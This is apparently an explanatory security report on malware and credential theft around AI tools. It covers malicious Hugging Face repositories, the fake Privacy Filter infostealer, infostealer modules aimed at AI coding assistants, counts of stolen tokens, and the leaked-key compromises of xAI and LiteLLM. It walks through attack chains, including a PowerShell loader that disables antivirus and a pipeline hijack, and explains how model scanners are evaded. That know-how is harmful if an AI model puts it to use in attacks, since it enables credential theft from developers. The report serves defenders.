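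Siddiq and colleagues then checked the code with several tools that look for risky programming. One of them, Bandit, flagged code in 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories. About 78% of its findings there were "assert" statements, which are low-risk. Findings like these are signs of careless programming but little evidence of malware.

They also ran ModelScan and three other scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses, which flagged nothing in the code that would run during loading. This is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly inspect saved model files rather than the Python code around them.

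In 2024, Hugging Face's library for loading datasets ran any loading script that came with a dataset by default, without asking the user. Zhao and colleagues found such scripts in 6,578 of 176,386 datasets. Nine were malicious, and one of those was a full infostealer that closed the Chrome browser, decrypted the saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to the attacker. At the time, Hugging Face was planning to require trust_remote_code for these scripts as well.

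### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds and removes personal information in text. A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer identified the copy as malicious on 7 May, when it topped the site's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is the main account of the attack.

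The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's document about the model. The instructions differed in one place, where users were told to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and Mac.

The script loader.py first printed fake training results so that it seemed to be preparing a model. It then called a function that was named as if it checked the files for damage but actually fetched a command from a public site for sharing text snippets. The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository.

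Next, the script ran the command in a hidden PowerShell window. PowerShell is a Windows tool for running commands, so on Linux and Mac computers this step failed without an error message and the attack ended. On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's built-in antivirus to ignore the file it was about to download. The second script then downloaded the infostealer and started it through a scheduled task with a name similar to that of Microsoft's browser updater. It deleted the task seconds later, so the malware would not have restarted after a reboot, but by then it would probably have stolen the data it targeted.

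The infostealer was a program of about one megabyte, written in the programming language Rust. It checked whether it was running on an analyst's test machine. It then collected several kinds of data at once:

- cookies, saved logins and the keys to decrypt them, from Chrome, Firefox and related browsers
- Discord account data
- cryptocurrency wallets and browser extensions
- settings files for programs that connect to other machines, such as FileZilla
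- screenshots of every monitor, and details of the computer

HiddenLayer's list doesn't include model weights, datasets, Hugging Face tokens or .env files. The attacker used a model as bait for people interested in AI, but the program was an ordinary infostealer. It could still have been very damaging to a machine-learning team, because a stolen browser cookie may give access to the website where the team manages its rented machines. Text inside the program suggests that it also looked for SSH keys.

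#### Did loading the model start it?

HiddenLayer describes users being told to run the scripts themselves, and mentions no setting that would have made the Transformers library run them automatically. The Hacker News (2026) gives the same account. Some other accounts get this wrong. Martinez (2026), for example, writes in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* that loader.py ran when a user called from_pretrained, the usual command for loading a model with Transformers.

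If HiddenLayer is right, people who only downloaded the repository were not infected. HiddenLayer advises Windows users who ran one of the files to treat their machines as fully compromised. Leaving trust_remote_code off would not have protected anyone who followed the repository's instructions.

#### Popularity and related repositories

The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. It's harder to tell how many of the downloads were real, and nobody has published a count of infected machines.

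Some of the same accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six other repositories on 24 April. All six were named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek and contained a nearly identical loader.py, which fetched its command from the same address. Five had "GGUF" in their names, so a cautious user might have picked one because of its format. The format of the weights made no difference, since the malicious code was in the script.

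It's less clear who was responsible. HiddenLayer saw the attacker's download site distribute a different program, which contacted a server known from an earlier attack through npm. That attack installed ValleyRAT, a remote-control program that The Hacker News says only the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox uses. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns only "possibly linked". Martinez presents the link to Silver Fox as settled, but a shared server isn't enough to prove it.

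### Why most flagged models are harmless

Hugging Face has outside companies scan its public models. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the company had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, an average of almost seven per flagged model. If each of these models had its own repository, about 3.7% of the scanned repositories had a flagged model.

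Protect AI's figure of 51,700 is not a count of malware. The company treats any ability to run code as unsafe, "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocent. This rule is defensible for a company deciding what to let onto its network, but it also flags a pickle file that calls an unusual function to rebuild a harmless model, and it may flag a Keras model with a custom layer. An earlier Protect AI scan, which used similar reasoning, covered more than 400,000 models and found 3,354 with functions that could run code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe.

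JFrog examined the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. Many involved getattr, a Python function that retrieves part of an object by name. Scanners flag getattr because an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but image-recognition models often use it for ordinary purposes. JFrog also found over 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. It argues that people stop reading warnings when there are so many.

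JFrog published its 96% figure while announcing a rival scanner, so the figure deserves some caution. Zhao and colleagues, who are mostly university researchers, independently found a similar result. In their study, getattr accounted for 91.2% of the suspicious function uses in models and dataset scripts, and none of those uses was malicious.

Their study also gives the best available count of actually malicious models. They examined 705,991 Hugging Face models on an internal copy of the site kept by the Chinese financial company Ant Group. Their system extracted suspicious code from each file without running it, then traced how the code handled data, such as whether it read secret settings and passed them to a function that sends data over the internet. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

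They found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used custom layers in Keras. Some were only proofs of concept, uploaded by researchers to show that an attack was possible. Others opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Ten models with reverse shells came from one account, which had labelled them "for research use", but they did connect to outside servers. An attacker with a reverse shell can steal whatever the user can read, but has to choose what to take. Infostealers, which collect credentials automatically, can account for only some of the 91 models, so they must be rarer than one model in 7,800.

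This count is a minimum, since nobody has a complete list of malicious models to compare it with. It is also from mid-2024, and the researchers saw malicious uploads generally increase over the previous two years.

### What scanners miss

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some of which were made for testing. Two were scanners. ModelScan searches the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, while ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what happens. The other two were restricted loaders, which permit only approved functions. One was PyTorch's, and the other was the researchers' own PickleBall, which analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need.

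| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

Most of ModelScan's warnings would be false, despite its respectable error rates, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose a site has a million models, and one in 7,800 is malicious, as in Zhao and colleagues' study. ModelScan would catch about 114 of the roughly 128 malicious models, but it would also flag 6.3% of the harmless ones, about 63,000. Only about one warning in 550 would be correct. The real proportion would differ, because Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan only on pickle models, but even a scanner ten times as precise would give far more false warnings than correct ones.

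Of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed, five used functions that weren't on its list, and three fetched the harmful part only while loading. JFrog gives a similar example, in which a model that scanners had marked as safe quietly downloaded and loaded a second, malicious one. A longer list would catch some of these, but attackers can also read the list and avoid the functions on it. ModelTracer doesn't flag reading or writing files as suspicious, which is a weakness that matters for credential theft.

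The restricted loaders blocked all the malicious models because they allow only what is on an approved list. They also block many harmless models, which tempts users to switch the protection off. Kellas and colleagues concede that an attacker might combine approved functions into something harmful, although they know of no case.

All these tools work on saved model files, so none would have stopped someone from running the fake Privacy Filter's script. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face also runs an ordinary virus scanner on every uploaded file. They found no public record of Kaggle, another large model-sharing site, doing the same. But the infostealer was never on Hugging Face. The repository contained only a short script that fetched a command from elsewhere, and the attacker could have kept a harmless command there until the scan was over.

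## Are ordinary infostealers now looking for AI credentials?

During 2026, the developers of several infostealers that criminals use against the general public added AI tools to their target lists. The malware had already been collecting AI credentials without looking for them, because the browser cookies it steals include those that keep users logged in to ChatGPT or Claude.

### An assistant's files, February 2026

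In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, reported that malware had copied the files of someone's OpenClaw assistant. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their email and other accounts.

The stolen settings file contained a gateway token, which a program presents when it connects to the assistant. Another file held the private key that identifies the victim's device. The malware also took files that described how the assistant should behave, and memory files with information about its owner. Hudson Rock expects such memory files to include private messages and calendar entries, but doesn't quote any.

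A thief with the gateway token could connect to the assistant remotely if its owner had left it reachable from the internet. The security firm SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News (2026). With the private key, the thief could sign messages as the victim's device and perhaps pass checks meant to admit only known devices. Hudson Rock describes one infected machine and doesn't report that anyone used the data stolen from it.

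Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since 2018. It had no component for OpenClaw, but its general search for certain file types and folder names picked up the assistant's files. It isn't entirely clear how accidental this was. Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of the names in the search, and if an operator had added that name to the target list, the theft was partly deliberate.

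Hudson Rock predicted that infostealer developers would soon write modules especially for AI agents.

### AI tools on the target lists

The prediction came true within about three months. In May, Vincent and Rousseau (2026), in *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware*, decoded the target list of a variant of Amatera, an infostealer that criminals rent. The list gave the exact location of the files in which two AI coding assistants, Cline and Continue, store API keys, so someone must have looked up those locations.

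Adding a tool to such a list takes little work. Rubín points out that many infostealers, including LummaC2, receive their collection rules from a server. An operator who adds a path there can start collecting a new tool's files from machines that are already infected. Rubín found rules for Claude, Cursor and OpenCode in the Remus family, and for Claude and Cursor in the CallbackBeaver family. On Macs, Djinn Stealer collects data from six AI coding tools. By September 2026, Rubín wrote, AI-agent data was appearing in another infostealer's rules "almost every day".

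#### Kynx

SOCRadar's *Cracking Kynx* (2026) describes Kynx, an infostealer whose seller advertised it in January on a Turkish forum for game cheats and said he had used Google's Gemini to help write it. The copy SOCRadar analysed, which dates from 3 June, has a module called DevGrabber that copies data from seven AI tools (Claude Code, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Codex and Codeium) and from VS Code, a general code editor. For several of these programs, the module takes the local database of session and workspace data, according to Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026).

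Kynx displays a fake system update when it starts, so SOCRadar suspects that criminals spread it through pirated software or web pages that trick people into running a command. SOCRadar hasn't confirmed either route and doesn't say how many victims there are.

#### Aoki

Aoki shows the change most clearly because analysts can compare it with older versions. When the security company Symantec first saw Aoki earlier in 2026, it collected data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, but not from AI tools. On 15 October Symantec reported that new versions also take files belonging to AI coding assistants (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The newest version looks for Claude's settings file, cookies from the Claude and ChatGPT desktop programs, and two files used by OpenAI's Codex. It also takes AWS credentials and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant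 and Kiro.

Aoki mainly collects credentials and session files rather than source code, although Cursor's local database may contain fragments of code and past chats. 一色 (2026) points out in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている*, a Japanese article on thefts of AI keys, that Symantec hasn't said how many victims there are, who runs the malware or what anyone did with the stolen AI credentials.

On 23 October another security company, Check Point, described an infostealer it calls Aokigahara, with a module named "aisessions" that collects only AI tools' tokens and settings. Judging only by the name, this is probably the malware Symantec calls Aoki, which Symantec named after the word "Aokigahara" inside the program. Check Point could not confirm that anyone had resold or reused the credentials, according to Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*.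 Check Point also found a separate module for developers' cloud and code-repository credentials, but no proof that attackers use the two modules together.

### Plugins that asked for the key

Some malware collects AI keys as victims enter them, so it doesn't need to search for them. JetBrains makes code editors and runs a marketplace for third-party plugins. *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* (Makari, 2026) reports that at least 15 plugins there posed as AI coding assistants. They worked as advertised, offering chat, code review and help with tests. To use one, a developer pasted in her API key for an AI provider such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. When she clicked "Apply", the plugin saved the key and also sent an unencrypted copy to the attacker's server.

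The plugins came from seven seller accounts but shared most of their code. The earliest appeared at the end of October 2025, and new ones were still coming out in June 2026. JetBrains reviews plugins by hand before it lists them, but a few lines that copy a key are easy to miss in a program that has a good reason to handle keys. The plugin's owner also ran a paid tier, in which the server sent users a working key. Makari suggests, only as a theory, that these keys may have been stolen from other users.

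The marketplace's counters for the 15 plugins add up to 69,990 downloads, but there were probably far fewer victims. Two plugins account for 53,298 of the downloads, and Makari lists their release dates as 9 and 10 June. If those are the dates they first appeared, each was downloaded over 25,000 times within three weeks, whereas a plugin from the same group had 1,121 downloads after seven months. Makari warns that sellers can easily inflate the counter, and some of the listings also had fake five-star reviews.

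Not everyone who installed a plugin would have lost a key. Some people presumably never entered one, and the code that Makari published sends only keys that begin with a certain prefix and are exactly 51 characters long.

### False installers for AI tools

Criminals also use the names of AI tools to get ordinary infostealers onto developers' machines. Installing a tool such as Claude Code often means copying a command from a web page into a terminal, so a developer who does this on a fake page notices nothing odd.

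Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, described one such campaign in March 2026. People who searched for "Claude Code download" saw a paid advertisement above the real results. The advertisement led to a copy of the official instructions with a different command, which installed Amatera on Windows and another infostealer, AMOS, on Macs. Gadget's *Claude AI popularity inspires hackers* (2026) reports that the attackers used the same approach with OpenClaw and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Three months earlier, criminals had bought advertisements for fake instructions for installing OpenAI's Atlas browser.

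Vincent and Rousseau counted 88 web addresses that imitated AI and developer tools, more than 30 of them posing as Claude Code. On 14 May, 32 of the 88 were still active, and ten of those were less than a week old. The researchers think the pages probably belong to several overlapping campaigns. Attackers also target OpenClaw users through malicious "skills", add-ons that combine instructions with code. The security company Acronis identified more than 575 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). This count also includes skills that installed remote-control programs or cryptocurrency miners, so the number that delivered infostealers is smaller.

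A lure aimed at AI developers is weak evidence of what the malware takes. The Amatera variant looked for AI keys, but the security firm Ontinue examined a fake Claude Code page whose malware took cookies, passwords and payment data from browsers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026). EclecticIQ (2026) investigated fake pages for Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The infostealer they spread also collected sessions for Slack, Microsoft Teams and other workplace programs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning* (2026) reports. EclecticIQ's researchers concluded that the malware's authors were deliberately targeting developers and business users.

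A fake "free" copy of Claude Opus 5 delivered RevStealer, an infostealer that targets browsers, wallets, password managers and gaming profiles. In SC Media's *RevStealer malware spread through fake Claude Opus 5 download*, Shmuel Uzan of the security firm Morphisec called it "not novel in what it steals". In October, Check Point found fake ChatGPT and Claude desktop programs that installed a cryptocurrency miner rather than an infostealer. The same loader could install other malware later, according to Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026).

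### Counting AI credentials in stolen data

The best figures come from Okta, a company that sells login systems to businesses. Sellers of stolen data give some of it away to attract subscribers, and on 2 August 2026 one of them released a free batch on Telegram. It contained 5,871 folders, each with data from one infected machine, and the machines were in 162 countries.

Okta's researchers searched the folders for text that matched the token formats of different services. They removed duplicates, counted the machines that had tokens for each service, and checked how many tokens had not expired by the day of the release.

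| Service | Different tokens | Not expired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Anthropic's tokens were on 6.9% of the 5,871 machines, and 29% of the tokens had not expired. Some machines had several tokens, so at most 164 machines (2.8%) had an unexpired one.

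OpenAI isn't in the table because it uses encrypted tokens, which Okta counted separately. OpenAI had issued most of the 2,937 encrypted login tokens in the data. OpenAI's share would be well over twice Anthropic's total, but Okta doesn't give the number of machines.

Working API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, so at most one machine in 245 had one.

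#### Why an unexpired token matters

A stolen session token can let a thief bypass multi-factor authentication because the user has already completed it. On later requests, the service normally checks only the token, either by looking it up in its own records or by verifying its digital signature.

A stolen token may not work even before its expiry date, because the service may have cancelled it, for instance when the user logged out. A company can also accept connections only from its own network, or watch for stolen data and lock the affected accounts. Okta says thieves would "in theory" try the unexpired tokens first, so 164 is an upper limit for the Anthropic tokens that still worked that day.

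#### Why this isn't a rate for developers

All 5,871 machines were already infected, and Okta didn't determine which of them belonged to developers, so the 6.9% is not the share of AI developers that infostealers have robbed. One machine belonged to someone in Israel who had downloaded a copy of the computer game Hearts of Iron IV with Remus hidden inside. The data from that machine included a ChatGPT session. Many of the other owners were probably ordinary chatbot users too.

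The batch is also not a random sample of infected machines, because the seller chose what to give away. The true share among infected machines would be higher if the seller kept the best data for paying customers or removed valuable AI accounts first, and could be lower if the seller picked folders that would impress customers. Calculating a rate for developers would require a known group of developers and a count of how many had lost a token.

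Okta overstates the result in its conclusion, where it says it found AI-related tokens on "the majority of infected machines". In its table, only Google's tokens were on more than half of the machines, and those are for Google's general login, which also covers Gmail and Google's other services. The tokens may give access to Gemini, but most people with a Google account didn't open it to use Gemini.

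### How the larger counts compare

Two other companies report much bigger numbers, which measure different things. For *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026), SOCRadar searched infostealer data from 2025 for the web addresses of AI and developer services. It found over 3.1 million records for OpenAI, 204,000 for Replit (an online coding tool) and 186,000 for Hugging Face.

These are records, not people. The dataset came from about 704,000 infected machines, an average of more than four OpenAI records per machine. The counts are also inconsistent, because the four largest services have almost 3.6 million records between them, but SOCRadar's quarterly figures can't add up to more than about 3.3 million. SOCRadar may have removed duplicates from only one of the counts. The records probably include many saved passwords, some of them out of date, and SOCRadar doesn't say how many still worked.

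Rubín's figures come from Gen Digital's antivirus programs on Windows, which detected Amatera or Remus for tens of thousands of customers over three months. This suggests that infostealers that target AI tools are in wide circulation. But the antivirus may have stopped the malware before it took anything, some customers may have been counted for both Amatera and Remus, and many have probably never installed a coding assistant. For comparison, Gen Digital detected infostealers of any kind for more than 3.3 million customers in the first half of 2026, and for over 500,000 in a typical month.

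SOCRadar's data also suggests that the theft of AI-related records was incidental. Lumma (another name for LummaC2), RedLine and StealC produced about 86% of the stolen data in its study, which SOCRadar attributes to their large share of all infections rather than to any interest in developers. The countries with the most victims, led by India, were those with many internet users rather than the biggest markets for AI. The data predates the AI modules that analysts described in 2026, so criminals had already collected millions of AI-related records without special effort.

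Nobody has published a count of credentials taken by DevGrabber, by Aoki's new versions or through Amatera's rules for Cline and Continue. Okta's count of 561 Anthropic tokens doesn't measure what the new modules have stolen, because those tokens were in the standard file format for browser cookies, which infostealers have collected for years.

### Are AI keys now a primary target?

Vincent and Rousseau say ordinary infostealers are now looking for AI credentials. They call the Amatera variant the first infostealer built specifically to steal API keys from AI coding assistants, but the target list they decoded suggests otherwise. Their employer, Straiker, sells protection for companies that use such assistants.

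| Malware | AI targets | Other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Amatera variant | Cline, Continue and the AI browser Comet | Over 65 browsers, 175 wallet extensions and 100 desktop wallets |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | Over 20 browsers |
| Kynx | Seven AI tools and VS Code | 65 wallet extensions, 19 desktop wallets, 16 gaming platforms, 9 VPN services |
| Aoki | Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant, Kiro | Dozens of browsers, wallets, password managers, chat programs |
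| JetBrains plugins | API keys that users enter | None reported |

The browser figure for Remus is from Check Point Research. Vincent and Rousseau describe Amatera's list as "massive and indiscriminate", and acknowledge that the attackers may simply have added popular developer tools to it. The last program in that campaign redirects cryptocurrency payments to the attackers by changing the payment addresses, which suggests they expected most of their income to come from stolen cryptocurrency.

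The length of a target list is only a rough guide to what its author wants. There are hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets, and each needs its own entry, while a few entries cover most of the popular coding assistants. Entries also differ in value, and one for Cline might bring in more money than 50 for obscure wallets.

The amount of work put into each kind of theft is probably better evidence. Kynx tries four methods of extracting browser passwords in turn until one works. It saves sessions for Instagram, TikTok, Spotify and other services, along with instructions for using those sessions. SOCRadar's list of these services includes Google's general login but has no separate entry for ChatGPT, Claude or any coding assistant. Kynx also sorts the stolen data into 13 categories before uploading it, two of them for games and none for AI tools. By this measure, AI credentials are an extra for Kynx's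 customers. Aokigahara's separate module suggests a stronger interest in them, and BlackFog (2026) likewise found that an infostealer called Bee Stealer deliberately collects Codex and Claude data.

Symantec infers from Aoki's list that criminals now consider AI credentials as valuable as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. The list shows that Aoki's developers thought these credentials worth collecting, but it contains no prices to compare. Only the JetBrains plugins clearly had AI keys as their main target, since Makari reports nothing else that they stole.

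Criminals can also pick out AI accounts after the theft. Okta found a tool for sorting stolen data that lets its user select session tokens for AI services. A buyer with such a tool can search data from any infostealer that copies browser cookies, even one that was not designed to target AI services. This may be why general-purpose infostealers still matter to AI companies. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* names Vidar, Lumma, StealC and RedLine among the malware that criminals have used to collect such logins. It also reports that Anthropic found cases in which intruders appeared to be using up customers' paid Claude allowance.

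## Why can one leaked key lead to a large breach?

Malware can steal a key, but developers also publish keys by accident, often by uploading a settings file with their code. Either way, the damage depends on what the key opens, how long it keeps working and which other keys it leads to. In October 2026 LiteLLM lost control of its release process because of a key it had published by mistake in May. The company noticed the mistake at the time but never cancelled the key.

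### What makes a stolen key useful

Most API keys are bearer tokens, so anyone who has the key can use it. The security firm Dragos showed that intruders readily use keys they find. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts through companies that host AI models, and planted unique web links and credentials in them. Each planted secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved someone had read that prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that intruders used the planted AWS keys for tens of thousands of requests. Some services can tie a key to a second secret that never leaves the owner's machine, which makes a copied key useless elsewhere. This gives little protection if the thief can run programs on that machine.

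Many keys have no expiry date and work until someone revokes them by telling the service to refuse them. People only revoke a key if they know or suspect that it has leaked, so an expiry date limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices. Teams often don't set one because a program stops working when its key expires. Rented machines and build pipelines can avoid this problem by requesting a new short-lived token whenever they need one.

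A key can often do far more than the program using it needs. A service that summarises letters only needs to call one model, but its key may also be able to read stored files, change settings or create more keys. If a thief uses it to create another key, revoking the first one no longer shuts the thief out. Developers understandably give programs too much access because a key with full permissions works at once, while a restricted one may cause errors until somebody finds the missing permission.

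Programs need their keys in readable form, and readable copies end up in other places, such as logs. LiteLLM reported one such fault in March 2026, a few days before that month's attack. Its customers can add their own checks, called guardrails, to screen requests passing through the gateway. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM's log could include the caller's API key in plain text. Administrators could then read the key in the spending records, as could anyone with access to the company's monitoring data. A team that encrypted its keys in storage could still have exposed them this way.

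People and programs also share keys. If three engineers and five programs use the same key, the service's records show a single user, so it's hard to tell which requests came from a thief. The key also needs every permission that any of the eight needs. Revoking it interrupts everyone's work, so people put it off or first check whether the leak was serious. Separate keys avoid these problems, but someone then has to keep track of all eight.

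A key for an AI provider also lets its holder spend money. Suppose a team normally spends $30 a day on a language model. A thief who runs the same model around the clock could spend thousands of dollars over a weekend, and the team might not find out until the invoice arrives. This crime is common enough to have a name, LLMjacking. A hard spending limit stops the loss, whereas an alert only helps if someone reads it in time. But if the limit covers the whole account, a thief who uses it up also takes the team's own service offline, so a limit for each key is better. Spending limits do little to protect data, because downloading 4 million short letters from a storage bucket costs only a few dollars at ordinary cloud prices.

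The last weakness is that someone who has uploaded a key by mistake usually deletes the file first. Git keeps earlier versions, so the key remains in the project's history. A developer can overwrite that history, but not the copies other people have already taken, and GitHub may keep serving the old version to anyone who has its exact address. Companies such as GitGuardian constantly scan GitHub for new keys, and thieves can do the same. Once a key has been public, even for a few minutes, the only safe assumption is that someone has it. Revoking the key works because the service then refuses every copy.

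### A key to xAI's private models

An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a working key in a GitHub repository in early 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys first publicised the leak, and GitGuardian, which sells a service that finds leaked keys, then examined what the key gave access to.

GitGuardian found that the leaked key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (given extra training for a particular purpose). They included unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and models with names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies.

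GitGuardian sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March. The key still worked when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team on 30 April, 59 days later, perhaps partly because the first warning went only to the employee, who may not have seen it or understood how much the key gave access to. The security team told GitGuardian to report the leak through xAI's bug bounty programme, which handles reports of flaws from outsiders. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report whether xAI revoked the key at the same time.

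The key let its holder query the models, which is different from downloading their weights. A thief could have tried to extract details of the training data or used the answers to train an imitation model. Caturegli saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data, but he thought the models might reveal something about the companies' internal work. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, suggested that an attacker might also alter a model or plant code in xAI's software. The findings KrebsOnSecurity quoted don't show that the key allowed either, and the article reports no misuse.

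Truffle Security's search of training data showed that working keys in public places are not rare, but the xAI key was unusual because it gave access to so many private models at once.

### From a settings file to a poisoned release

LiteLLM's leaked key gave the attacker access to an internal tool, and the attacker needed several more steps to turn that access into an attack on the company's users. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account.

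On 27 May 2026 a configuration file went into a public LiteLLM repository called lite-harness. It contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes to GitHub repositories. The company soon spotted the error, overwrote the file's history and decided which keys it had to revoke. Nobody revoked the master key. (Jensen and Wang's post includes a link to the overwritten version of the file, so GitHub was probably still serving it in October.)

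The attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The company hasn't said how or when the attacker found it, so someone may have copied it in May and kept it.

#### The owner's token

The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes. LiteLLM had given it one belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, with that person's full permissions. The attacker extracted this token from the platform and could then control every repository the company had. The token came from GitHub's command-line program, and its owner had already passed multi-factor authentication when logging in. GitHub therefore didn't ask for it again, even for sensitive changes that normally require it.

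The attacker next stole the build pipeline's secrets. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker added code to temporary branches (separate working copies of the code) in two repositories between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC that day. The code made the pipeline run jobs that sent its secrets to an outside address, and the attacker deleted the records of both jobs minutes later. The secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers who could maintain the company's code.

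The attacker used some of the other stolen tokens to get into internal systems and search them for more credentials. Jensen and Wang say the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI providers' models.

#### The night of the release

On 21 October, at 10:08 UTC (just after 3 a.m. in California), the attacker began to alter the release pipeline so that it would fetch its code from a repository named Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. The attacker first submitted the change as an ordinary proposal, but it failed because the repository that controls releases had strict approval rules. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the rules and made the change directly.

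A LiteLLM release still needed one person to start it and another to approve it, so the attacker used a different stolen token for each step. The project's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the release |
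| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen AWS credentials |

The times come mainly from The Hacker News and from Jensen and Wang. Wiz puts the PyPI quarantine three minutes earlier, at 13:20. The final time is an estimate based on Martin's report that the tests began within about four and a half hours of the upload.

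LiteLLM learned of the attack almost an hour after Machluf's report. The Docker images stayed online longer than the PyPI version because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

#### What users lost

The malware used a startup hook, so it could run on machines where nobody used LiteLLM directly. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists among its targets credentials for Kubernetes, Docker and the three largest cloud services, along with SSH keys, saved browser logins and command history. The malware also looked for the login files of the AI tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. On a machine running the LiteLLM gateway, it tried to read the database where LiteLLM stores its owner's keys for AI providers.

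Wiz used ClickPy, a public database of PyPI downloads, to count about 49,000 downloads in just under two hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The count therefore excludes the Docker images, which carried labels such as "latest" that many servers fetch without naming a version. Customers who got LiteLLM from the company's private registry were unaffected.

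The AWS tests are better evidence of harm than the downloads, because they show that the malware had collected credentials and that someone was trying them. The attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could use almost three hours after PyPI had quarantined the package. The quarantine did not protect people who had already installed it, and they had to find and revoke their own keys within an afternoon. A one-hour token would have expired by then, though malware still on the machine might have been able to request another.

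When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0. That is weak reassurance so soon after the event, because after the March attack Hudson Rock did not link a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains until August.

#### A first explanation that was wrong

LiteLLM first said, on the day of the attack, that someone had probably entered an internal LiteLLM server through a recently patched flaw and taken the GitHub tokens from the server's logs. The company had seen Claude Code, in certain situations, include a user's GitHub token in a response, which a gateway might then log. Two days later, it replaced this account with the one about the master key. Early news reports, including Help Net Security's, still contain the first account.

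The difference matters to other companies that run LiteLLM because a software update wouldn't have stopped anyone from using a valid master key. Companies that read only the first account might conclude that they mainly needed to update the software.

### Where a better-managed key would have broken the chain

Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack at its first step. A 90-day expiry would also have stopped it, without anyone having to remember to revoke the key. The key existed by 27 May, so it would have expired by 25 August at the latest, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

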